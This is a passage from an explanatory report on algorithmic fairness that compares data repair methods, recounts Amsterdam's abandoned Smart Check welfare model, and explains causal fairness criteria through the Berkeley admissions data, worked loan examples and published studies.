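The massaged loan file shows how large this term can be. A race-blind model that approves anyone with a predicted chance above 50% would approve every high-income applicant and nobody else. These applicants make up 60% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group. The model wrongly approves 14.4% of the advantaged group and wrongly refuses 0.4%, while it wrongly approves 3.6% of the disadvantaged group and wrongly refuses 9.6%. The error bias is (14.4 − 0.4) − (3.6 − 9.6) = 20 points, so the model's errors restore the entire gap.

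Sampling is the other source. The file contains only some of the people the model will judge, so the gap among future applicants may differ from the gap in the file. If the model is chosen from a finite number H of candidates, the probability that the future gap exceeds the calculated one by more than a margin t is at most

4H² × exp(−n₁n₂t² / n)

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and n is their sum. With 10,000 records, equal groups and 100 candidates, the chance of exceeding a 10-point margin is below one in a million. For a 5-point margin, the formula gives a number above 1, which is no guarantee at all.

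Zhang, Wu and Wu also conclude that a repair should change only the labels if it is to carry this guarantee. Future applicants have unaltered features, so a model trained on altered ones is applied to a different population from the one it was trained on. Reweighing has the same problem even though it edits no entries. In the weighted loan file, 46% of the disadvantaged group has a high income, compared with 40% in reality. A lender could align new applicants' features too, but it would have to treat each applicant's data according to race.

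They tested the theory on artificial data generated from a causal model of Adult, the income dataset, in which the gap between men and women was 13 points. They drew training sets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 records, 100 times each.

| Records in training set | Gap in predictions after massaging | After massaging and correcting the model | After aligning features and correcting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
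| 500 | 6.8 points | 1.5 points | 9.2 points |
| 2,000 | 6.7 points | 1.6 points | 9.5 points |
| 10,000 | 6.1 points | 1.3 points | 10.7 points |

Both repairs had almost eliminated the gap in the training data, and a larger training set did little to help afterwards. The correction that made massaging work reverses some of the model's decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the applicant's group, so it reintroduces the protected attribute at the moment of decision. The guarantee also covers only the overall gap, so massaging qualifies for it even though it marked nearly every low-income advantaged applicant as a refusal.

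### How the methods compare

*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) compares 18 versions of 13 fairness methods on three real datasets. Five of the methods repair the data, including those of Kamiran and Calders and of Feldman and colleagues. Two of the five use causal ideas. The other eight methods either build fairness into the training algorithm or adjust a finished model's decisions.

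When the training data contained errors, methods that repair the data or alter the training often missed their fairness targets. Adjusting the finished model's decisions was more reliable and generally faster, but gave less control over the balance between fairness and accuracy. The results of data repair also varied noticeably with the kind of model trained afterwards. This weakens one of the main arguments for data repair, that an organisation can repair its data once and then use any model it likes.

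Methods that adjust decisions can also fail when a dataset changes slightly. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether common advice survives such changes. They generated artificial datasets from alternative causal graphs of the same original data, and found that two well-known methods for adjusting decisions were not robust in most cases. They also found that, under one graph of the Adult dataset, dropping features other than sex could widen the gap between men and women in correctly predicted high incomes by 15 points, while under another graph that fitted the data equally well, it narrowed the gap in every case, by up to 13 points. The study did not test reweighing, but its results are a reason for caution about any repair that has worked on only one version of a dataset.

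### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighing on a system that it then used on real people. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a republished investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from 2019. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city also knew the risks from an earlier national scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

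Smart Check used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology note, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

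The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with experts checking the flagged cases and no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
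| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

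The developers reweighted the training data by nationality to correct the model. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the rest, they did the reverse. Kamiran and Calders' formula changes the weights in the same directions when one group has more unfavourable labels.

The repair worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the gap in the last measure in the table grew substantially, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not rule out unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes.

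Before the live pilot, the city wrote in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

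Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved one. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer wrong flags, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The summary gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports worked from counts of right and wrong flags. But the city produced those counts, and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when doing so.

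Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold set too low, which is unsurprising because more than half the cases in the training data were worth investigating. But a low threshold does not readily explain why the errors moved from one group to another. Some of the change may be due to chance, since few of the 1,600 applicants would fall into each category of error. The bias may also have reversed because the weights had balanced the groups among people investigated in the past, who differed from the people applying in 2023.

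In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a review by the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to selecting the applications. The city's own analysis had found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

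## What does a causal model show that group statistics cannot?

Massaging, reweighing and similar repairs adjust the training data according to the size of the gap between two groups, whatever caused it. The same gap can arise whether or not the decision-maker discriminates. The usual example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley.

### The Berkeley admissions figures

For autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to Berkeley's graduate programmes. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, a DePaul University course page.

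Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined these figures in the journal Science in 1975. Each department chose its own students, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible for the gap. Of 85 departments, only four showed a significant bias against women, while six showed one against men. Women had applied more often to departments that turned away most applicants of either sex. After allowing for this, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

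*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Women who applied | Women admitted | Men who applied | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 82% | 825 | 62% |
| B | 25 | 68% | 560 | 63% |
| C | 593 | 34% | 325 | 37% |
| D | 375 | 35% | 417 | 33% |
| E | 393 | 24% | 191 | 28% |
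| F | 341 | 7% | 373 | 6% |
| Total | 1,835 | 30% | 2,691 | 45% |

About half of these men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. To remove the effect of this difference, Freedman and colleagues applied each sex's admission rates to the same mix of departments. The adjusted admission rates were 39% for men and 43% for women.

The Berkeley gap is often quoted as 14 points, but the campus-wide figures differ by only nine. The larger gap appears to come from these six departments, where the rates before rounding are about 44.5% and 30.3%. Freedman and colleagues note that the bias looks worse in these departments than on the campus as a whole.

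### Two universities with the same gap

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, reduce the case to a simple causal model. Half of the women apply to science departments and the rest to arts and humanities, while 70% of the men choose science. The university then decides without regard to sex:

admission probability = 0.1 + 0.7 (if the applicant chose science)

It admits 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 45% of women and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 59% of men. The gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 points, all of it due to the choice of department.

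Now imagine a biased university, where half of each sex choose science but men receive a bonus:

admission probability = 0.1 + 0.7 (if the applicant chose science) + 0.14 (if the applicant is a man)

This university also admits 45% of women and 59% of men, so an auditor who knows only each applicant's sex and result could not tell the universities apart, even with millions of records. (Plečko and Bareinboim's own version of the biased university has the same 14-point gap but different admission rates.)

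Reweighing, which uses only this information, gives both universities the same weights. With equal numbers of men and women, the results are as follows.

| Applicants | Sex-blind university | Sex-blind, reweighed | Biased university | Biased, reweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, science | 80% | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Men, science | 80% | 75% | 94% | 92% |
| Women, arts | 10% | 13% | 10% | 13% |
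| Men, arts | 10% | 8% | 24% | 19% |
| All women | 45% | 52% | 45% | 52% |
| All men | 59% | 52% | 59% | 52% |

Reweighing closes the overall gap in both cases. But it creates a preference for women within each department in the sex-blind university's data, and it leaves much of the preference for men in the biased university's data.

Comparing men and women within departments, as Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell did, distinguishes the two universities, because the difference is zero at one and 14 points at the other. This comparison needs only counting, but the causal model provides the reason for choosing it over the overall comparison. Department is a mediator between sex and admission, so holding it fixed leaves only the direct influence of sex. This reasoning depends on the causal graph being correct.

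### When comparing within departments misleads

The comparison can fail if an unrecorded factor influences both the choice of department and the decision. The statistician William Kruskal raised this kind of objection with Bickel, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl has since discussed it.

Suppose that half of each sex are well prepared for graduate study, and that the admissions file does not record this. Well-prepared applicants are more likely to choose science, and also more likely to win a place wherever they apply:

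admission probability = 0.4 (if science) + 0.5 (if well prepared) + 0.06 (if a man)

As before, 50% of women and 70% of men choose science. If preparation is distributed as shown below, the bonus for men is no longer visible.

| Applicants | Share who are well prepared | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women, science | 80% | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 80% |
| Men, science | 68% | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.06 = 80% |
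| Women, arts | 20% | 0.5 × 0.20 = 10% |
| Men, arts | 8% | 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.06 = 10% |

The recorded data are now identical to those of the sex-blind university, department by department, yet this university favours men by six points. Men and women are equally well prepared overall, but not within departments. Women are less inclined to choose science, so those who do are more often well prepared. The men who choose arts, against the usual pattern for men, are mostly the less prepared. The bonus for men therefore cancels the six-point lead that women would otherwise have in both departments.

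Without the bonus, the university would treat the sexes alike but appear to favour women. The same could be true of Berkeley. Perhaps department A preferred women, or the 108 women who applied there were stronger candidates than the 825 men. We cannot tell which from data on sex, department and decision alone.

Plečko and Bareinboim note that, in general, when there is a hidden cause of this kind, the data can still determine the total effect of the protected attribute but not the part that passes through the mediator. In the example, six of the 14 points are direct and eight come from the choice of department, but the recorded data would fit equally well if none were direct and all 14 came from the choice of department. An analyst who draws a causal graph without an arrow for a hidden cause is asserting that there is none, though drawing the graph does not reveal whether one exists.

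### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow among dozens of variables is difficult. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore propose a template, the standard fairness model, which sorts the variables into four sets:

- X, the protected attribute
- Z, the confounders, which the protected attribute does not influence but which may vary with it, such as age
- W, the mediators, which the protected attribute may influence, such as education
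- Y, the outcome

X and Z may each influence W and Y, and W may influence Y. A two-headed arrow between X and Z represents unrecorded history that links them. For example, one racial group in a dataset may be younger on average even though race does not cause age. Apart from that link, the template assumes no hidden common causes between the sets. The analyst does not have to decide how the variables within Z or within W influence one another, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this does not change the main effects they measure.

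The analyst still has to decide which set each variable belongs to, and that choice can be contentious. In the loan example, the postcode is a mediator because race influences where people live. Plečko and Bareinboim list it among the possible confounders because they do not want to claim that race determines location or the reverse. The choice determines whether the postcode's contribution to a gap counts as an effect of race.

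### Splitting a gap into three parts

With the variables sorted, the gap divides into a direct part, an indirect part that passes through the mediators, and a spurious part that comes from the confounders. Let x₀ be the disadvantaged group and x₁ the advantaged one, and write Y(x₁, W(x₀)) for the outcome a person would have if the decision-maker treated them as a member of x₁ while their mediators stayed as they would be in x₀. Y(x₀) and Y(x₁) are the outcomes if the person belonged to that group in both respects. The three effects are:

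- direct: DE = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) = 1 | x₀) − P(Y(x₀) = 1 | x₀)
- indirect: IE = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) = 1 | x₀) − P(Y(x₁) = 1 | x₀)
- spurious: SE = P(Y(x₁) = 1 | x₀) − P(Y = 1 | x₁)

and the gap is

P(Y = 1 | x₁) − P(Y = 1 | x₀) = DE − IE − SE

The indirect and spurious effects are subtracted because they run in the opposite direction, from x₁ to x₀, so a negative indirect effect widens the gap.

In the loan example, the bank approved 32% of the disadvantaged group. If it had given them the 0.1 it adds for advantaged applicants, with their incomes and postcodes unchanged, it would have approved 42%. If their incomes and postcodes had also been those of advantaged people, it would have approved 60%, which is the advantaged group's actual rate. DE is therefore 42 − 32 = 10 points, and IE is 42 − 60 = −18 points. SE is 60 − 60 = 0 because the example has no confounders. The gap is 10 − (−18) − 0 = 28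 points.

None of these counterfactual rates appears in the bank's records, but under the standard fairness model the analyst can compute them. The direct effect becomes an average of ordinary comparisons between people with the same confounders and mediators:

DE = Σ [P(y | x₁, z, w) − P(y | x₀, z, w)] × P(w | x₀, z) × P(z | x₀)

where the sum runs over all combinations of z and w. For Berkeley, with women as x₀ and department as the only mediator, this means taking the difference between men's and women's admission rates in each department and weighting it by the number of women who applied there. Across the six departments, the result is almost exactly zero. On this calculation, the whole 14-point gap is indirect.

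Weighting by the men's applications instead gives a direct effect of seven points in favour of women and an indirect effect of 21 points in favour of men. The results differ because department A, where women did much better than men, attracted 31% of the men but only 6% of the women. Both calculations are legitimate. They differ in whether one changes the treatment or the mediators first, and Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging them. The average is a direct effect of 3.5 points in favour of women and an indirect effect of about 18 points in favour of men. Even if one accepts the graph completely, the direct effect of sex at Berkeley can therefore be anything from zero to seven points, depending on the weighting.

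### Two decompositions of real data

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the method to Compas, a dataset on reoffending in Broward County, Florida. Non-White people were nine percentage points more likely than White people to be classified as high-risk. The confounders are age and sex, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Unlike the outcome in the loan example, this one is unfavourable, so a wider gap means more non-White people classified as high-risk.

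The estimated indirect effect was −5.3% (±0.4) and the spurious effect −4.3% (±0.9). Under the sign convention, both widen the gap. The paper gives no figure for the direct effect, but subtraction suggests that it is close to zero: 9 − 5.3 − 4.3 = −0.6. This estimate is rough because the nine points are rounded and the reported indirect effect is for non-White people, whereas the formula uses White people as its baseline.

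A direct effect near zero would mean that race hardly matters among people with the same age, sex and criminal record, but it would not rule out bias in the policing that produced the record. The split into direct, indirect and spurious effects can also be too coarse for a legal ruling. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a judge who allows the use of age, prior offences and the charge, but not sex or juvenile offences. The indirect and spurious effects then each mix permitted and forbidden influences.

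Their analysis of 2018 US census data on government employees shows a different pattern. Men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The direct effect was $9,980, and the indirect effect, through family status, education and work, was $5,126. The spurious effect, from age, race and nationality, was under $2,000. Most of the gap remains when the recorded mediators are held fixed. They treat that as evidence of disparate treatment, but the direct effect also includes any effect through mediators that the census did not record.

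### Why closing the gap does not remove its parts

A gap between groups can be zero even when the effects that add up to it are large. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that hires accountants based on a test. Women do better than men of the same age, and older applicants do better than younger ones. But women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the female applicants are younger. The two influences cancel, and the company hires men and women at the same rate. The decomposition gives a direct effect of zero, and opposite indirect and spurious effects of 14 points each. The result may be fair if the women moved willingly to other careers, but not if employers drove them out.

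Forcing a model to close its gap tends to create cancellations of this kind. The bank could meet demographic parity by keeping its rules for income and postcode and changing only the direct preference. It would deduct 14 points from every advantaged applicant's approval probability and add 14 to every disadvantaged applicant's, which closes the gap with the smallest average squared change in the probabilities. But the indirect effect would still favour the advantaged group by 18 points, and an 18-point direct preference for the disadvantaged group would offset it. This direct discrimination would be larger than the original, which favoured the advantaged group.

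In their Fair Prediction Theorem, Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this outcome is typical. They consider linear models that follow the standard fairness model, with the strength of each arrow drawn at random between −1 and 1. For each model, they take the most accurate linear predictor whose gap is zero. The probability that this predictor's direct, indirect and spurious effects are all zero is zero. Demographic parity requires only that the effects sum to zero, and the most accurate predictor that meets this requirement would make each effect zero only by coincidence.

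Effects that are almost never exactly zero might still nearly always be negligible. The paper therefore also proves that, for any given number of confounders and mediators, there is some margin around zero such that at most a quarter of the random models keep all three effects within it. The proof gives no useful size for the margin, and real institutions are not random draws, so the theorem alone does not establish that the leftover effects are large in practice.

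Their experiment on Compas partly fills this gap. They tested three methods: Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, one that builds demographic parity into training, and one that adjusts a finished model's decisions. All three substantially reduced the overall gap between White and non-White people, but none removed the separate effects. The obvious alternative is to constrain each effect considered unfair, which is the basis of the causal fairness criteria.

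Even a direct effect of zero can conceal discrimination, because it is an average. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. Half of the applicants are young, so the average direct effect of sex is zero. Calculating the effect separately for each age group reveals both biases, but only if the analyst has recorded age and thinks to divide the applicants by it.

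## How do causal criteria separate legitimate from discriminatory pathways?

Causal criteria limit a protected attribute's influence along particular paths of the causal graph, whereas demographic parity limits only the overall gap between groups. The main proposals differ in which paths they forbid and in whether they protect each individual or only a group on average.

### Counterfactual fairness

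The strictest proposal forbids every path. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other recorded features and U for the background variables, which are the unrecorded traits and randomness that the protected attribute does not influence. Ŷ with the subscript A←a is the prediction after an intervention that sets A to a. The prediction is counterfactually fair if

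P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′. Both sides describe a person with features x who actually belongs to group a. Only the hypothetical group differs.

Computing the right-hand side takes three steps, illustrated here with a low-income applicant from the disadvantaged group who lives outside the favoured postcodes. The bank's formula gives her a 10% chance of approval. In the loan model, her background variables are random draws between 0 and 1.

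1. Infer the background variables from her record. Her low income means that her first draw was between 0.4 and 1, and her postcode means that her second was between 0.3 and 1.
2. Change her race to the advantaged group. The cut-offs for a high income and a favoured postcode rise to 0.6 and 0.8.
3. Recompute everything that follows. She now has a high income with probability 1/3 and a favoured postcode with probability 5/7, so her chance of approval is 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 5/7 = 48%.

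The bank's formula therefore fails the criterion.

A model always satisfies counterfactual fairness if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence, even indirectly. Estimating those variables may still require the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignored race and charged more for red cars would overcharge that group, violating counterfactual fairness. If the relationships are linear, a model given both race and car colour satisfies the criterion, because it treats a red car as a sign of aggression only to the extent that the choice is unusual for the driver's group.

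The criterion also forbids practices that most lenders would consider reasonable. The bank could not use income as recorded, because race influences it, or even rely on a perfect forecast of who will repay. Kusner and colleagues describe prejudiced employers who turn away qualified members of one group, some of whom then default because they have no job. In that case race is a cause of default, and the lender may use only the part of the forecast that race did not influence.

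### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the idea on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and scores on the entrance exam, the LSAT. They believed that race and sex influence all three measures, so they could not use any recorded feature directly and built two fair models instead.

The first, Fair K, assumes that a hidden trait, knowledge, affects all three measures and is independent of race and sex. It estimates each student's knowledge and predicts from that alone. The second, Fair Add, makes the stronger assumption that each score is a contribution from race and sex plus an individual remainder. It predicts from the remainders, which are how far a student's scores lie above or below the model's estimate for someone of the same race and sex.

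| Model | What it predicts from | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Earlier grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Individual remainders | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The researchers measured root mean square error on the 20% of students they held out from training. The fair models' errors were 5–6% larger than the full model's. But the researchers calculated these errors against first-year grades, which they considered biased.

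Kusner and colleagues tested the full and unaware models for unfairness by assuming that the causal graph behind Fair K, which includes a hidden knowledge variable, was true. They generated artificial students from the graph and changed their race or sex. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference because sex hardly affected scores in the fitted graph. Because the test assumes the graph is correct, it cannot show how real students would have scored if their race or sex had been different. Kusner and colleagues warn that even experiments generally cannot refute such assumptions, and that analysts should treat these causal models as provisional.

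### Does it amount to demographic parity?

Fair Add compares each student with others of the same race and sex, which brings the groups' average predictions together. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this is to be expected because the two criteria named in their title are more or less equivalent.

If predictions depend only on background variables that have the same distribution in every group, then the predictions also have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity.

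Anyone can turn a predictor with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. The proof takes the predictor's own output, treats it as the estimate of a background variable, and bases the decision on that variable alone. This requires very little of the predictor. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income in the disadvantaged group and everyone with a low income in the advantaged group. It approves 40% of each group, so demographic parity holds exactly. But in the loan model, every approved member of the disadvantaged group would still have had a high income had she belonged to the advantaged group, and the lender would have refused her. The proof classifies this lender as counterfactually fair by treating approval itself as a trait that race does not affect.

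Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) had already shown that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness for a causal model specified in advance. Their own result lets the analyst choose the model afterwards.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who helped propose counterfactual fairness, rejects the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the basic case, but points out exceptions. A counterfactually fair model may use a confounder such as age, so approval rates can differ if one group is older. The implication also fails when a criterion forbids only some of the causal paths from the protected attribute to the decision.

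Against the second half, Silva offers a predictor that scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. When the feature is normally distributed, the scores have the same distribution in both groups. Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's feature value in one group and the value they would have had in the other. Someone with a score of 2 would have scored 2ρ on average in the other group, which is 2 if ρ is 1 but only 1 if ρ is 0.5. Nobody can estimate ρ, even from an experiment, because nobody observes the same person in both groups.

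Fair Add keeps each student's remainder the same whatever their race, which in effect assumes that ρ is 1. Silva grants that a predictor with demographic parity can be counterfactually fair under assumptions this strong, but attributes the result to the assumptions.

Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple rules for enforcing demographic parity were fairer, more accurate and faster than three algorithms from the original paper. Silva objects that their implementation of one of these algorithms merely deleted the protected attributes, which the original paper had argued against.

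Their practical warning still holds after the reply, at least for simple models. If there are no confounders and every path is forbidden, a counterfactually fair bank must approve both groups at the same rate, however much their incomes differ. Objections to demographic parity on those grounds therefore apply to counterfactual fairness too. But equal approval rates do not guarantee that the bank treats each applicant as it would have if they had belonged to the other group.

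### Resolving variables and proxies

A bank that wants to refuse loans to low earners needs a criterion that allows race to influence its decisions through income. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, propose two criteria that allow some influence. One treats race's influence as discriminatory unless it is justified, while the other treats it as legitimate unless there is a reason to object.

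From the sceptical viewpoint, every path from the protected attribute is suspect unless something justifies it. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If the bank treats income as resolving, the path through income is acceptable, but the direct arrow and the path through the postcode are not. If no variable is resolving, no path is acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this case as a causal analogue of demographic parity, although approval rates could still differ between groups because of a confounder.

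The benevolent viewpoint accepts every path except those that pass through a proxy. Writing R for the decision and P for the proxy, there is no proxy discrimination if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. The bank fails this test, because it would approve more applicants if they all lived in favoured postcodes than if none did. If it stopped rewarding the postcode, it would pass, even if it went on adding 0.1 for every advantaged applicant. To rule out that preference, it would have to count the race entry on the application as a proxy as well.

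Deleting a proxy is not always enough to pass. Suppose that living in a favoured postcode gives access to better jobs and so raises a person's income by £3,000 a year. A model that uses income but not postcode would still reward the postcode indirectly. For linear models, Kilbertus and colleagues show how to cancel this influence. If a feature X depends on race A, the proxy P and other causes N through the equation

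X = αA + βP + N

then the model should use X − βP. Here it would subtract £3,000 from the incomes of people in favoured postcodes, for which it has to know where they live. The correction must be the causal effect of £3,000 and not the whole difference in income between postcodes, which also reflects the racial groups who live there.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no statistical criterion can determine in general whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even when the resolving variables are known. They construct two causal models that produce identical data and the same best predictor. In one, the protected attribute affects the predictor only through a resolving variable, while in the other it also affects the predictor through another path.

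### The loan gap, path by path

Sorting variables in this way tells the bank which paths are unacceptable, but not how much each contributes to the gap. Path-specific effects supply the amounts. For a set of paths π, the effect of moving from group x₀ to group x₁ is

PE(π) = P(Y = 1 | do(x₁ along π, x₀ along all other paths)) − P(Y = 1 | do(x₀))

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* describes a way to compute the first term. The method samples the background variables and calculates every other variable for group x₀. It then recalculates those variables for group x₁, keeping the same background variables. Each recalculation uses the new values of the causes that feed into the variable along π and the old values of its other causes.

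The disadvantaged group's approval rate is 32%. Switching one path at a time to the advantaged group gives:

- direct path: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 42%
- path through postcode: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 42%
- path through income: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 40%

The effects are 10, 10 and 8 points. Zhang and colleagues would count the first two, or 20 of the 28 points, as discrimination. Both exceed the five points they suggest tolerating, a threshold they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975.

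The total depends on which attributes are admissible, meaning that they may influence the decision even though race influences them.

| Admissible attributes | Forbidden paths | Discriminatory part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Income and postcode | Direct | 10 points |
| Income | Direct, postcode | 20 points |
| Postcode | Direct, income | 18 points |
| None | Direct, postcode, income | 28 points |

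The data can't determine which row to choose, and who should choose is a separate question. The choice can also depend on the decision being made. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) consider an agency that hires construction workers. They would not allow an applicant's sex to influence hiring directly or through the number of children the applicant has, but they would allow it to influence hiring through a test of physical strength. They consider the same test inappropriate for an accounting job.

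The three effects in the loan example add up to 28 only because the bank's formula adds the contributions of income, postcode and race separately. Suppose it rewarded income and postcode only in combination:

approval probability = 0.1 + 0.5 (if income is high and the postcode is favoured) + 0.1 (if the applicant belongs to the advantaged group)

The bank would approve 44% of the advantaged group and 16% of the disadvantaged group, again a gap of 28 points. Switching one path at a time now gives 10 points for the direct path, 10 for postcode and 3 for income. The other five points appear only when income and postcode change together.

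The amount of discrimination remains ambiguous even if everyone agrees that only income is admissible. Giving disadvantaged applicants the direct preference and the other group's postcodes would raise their approval rate by 20 points, but taking both away from the advantaged group would lower its rate by 25. Zhang and colleagues note that direct and indirect discrimination need not add up to their combined effect.

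### Average effects and individual effects

The effects in the loan example are averages, and Zhang and colleagues and Nabi and Shpitser also propose limiting average effects. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) instead defines an effect for each person as the difference between two potential outcomes, one with the protected attribute switched along the unfair paths and one without the switch. In the loan example, this difference is 1 if the switch would get the person the loan, −1 if it would lose them the loan, and 0 if it would change nothing. The average can be zero when many individual differences cancel out, as with the company that was biased against young women and older men.

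Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, require that each person receive the decision they would have received if their protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. If the path through income is considered fair, the bank would have to give an applicant the decision she would have received with her actual income, but with the postcode and direct treatment she would have had in the advantaged group.

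A single formula covers both kinds of limit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, calculate the path-specific effect only among people who match some description o:

PCE(π | o) = P(Y = 1 with x₁ along π and x₀ elsewhere | o) − P(Y = 1 with x₀ everywhere | o)

If o is empty, this is the average effect. If o contains a person's whole record and π contains every path, requiring the effect to be zero gives counterfactual fairness. But a whole record describes everyone who shares it, so the applicant whose chance of approval rose from 10% to 48% represents many people. A third of them would have had a high income in the other group.

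Correcting individual records can also preserve accuracy that averaging loses. Nabi and Shpitser, like Chiappa and Gillam, used the Adult income dataset and removed the effect of sex that is direct or passes through marital status. In Nabi and Shpitser's unrestricted model, switching these paths from female to male multiplied a woman's odds of a high income by 3.16. Restricting this multiplier to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Their method replaces a person's recorded marital status, education and work with averages because they consider the recorded values contaminated by the unfair influence.

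Chiappa and Gillam subtract the estimated unfair influence from each of these features and keep the rest. After 15,000 training steps, their fair predictions were 79.4% accurate, compared with 82.7% for the uncorrected ones. But the correction also required training the model to remove remaining traces of sex from its background variables. After 20,000 steps, accuracy had dropped to 74%, no better than a trivial model, so the benefit depends on when training stops. They also warn that the predictions will probably not be fair if the assumed equations do not match the process that produced the data.

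A fairness constraint can reduce accuracy much less when it forbids less of the protected attribute's influence. On the Compas reoffending dataset, Nabi and Shpitser allowed race to act through prior convictions and restricted only its direct effect. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas deleting race reduced it to 64.0%.

### Justifiable fairness

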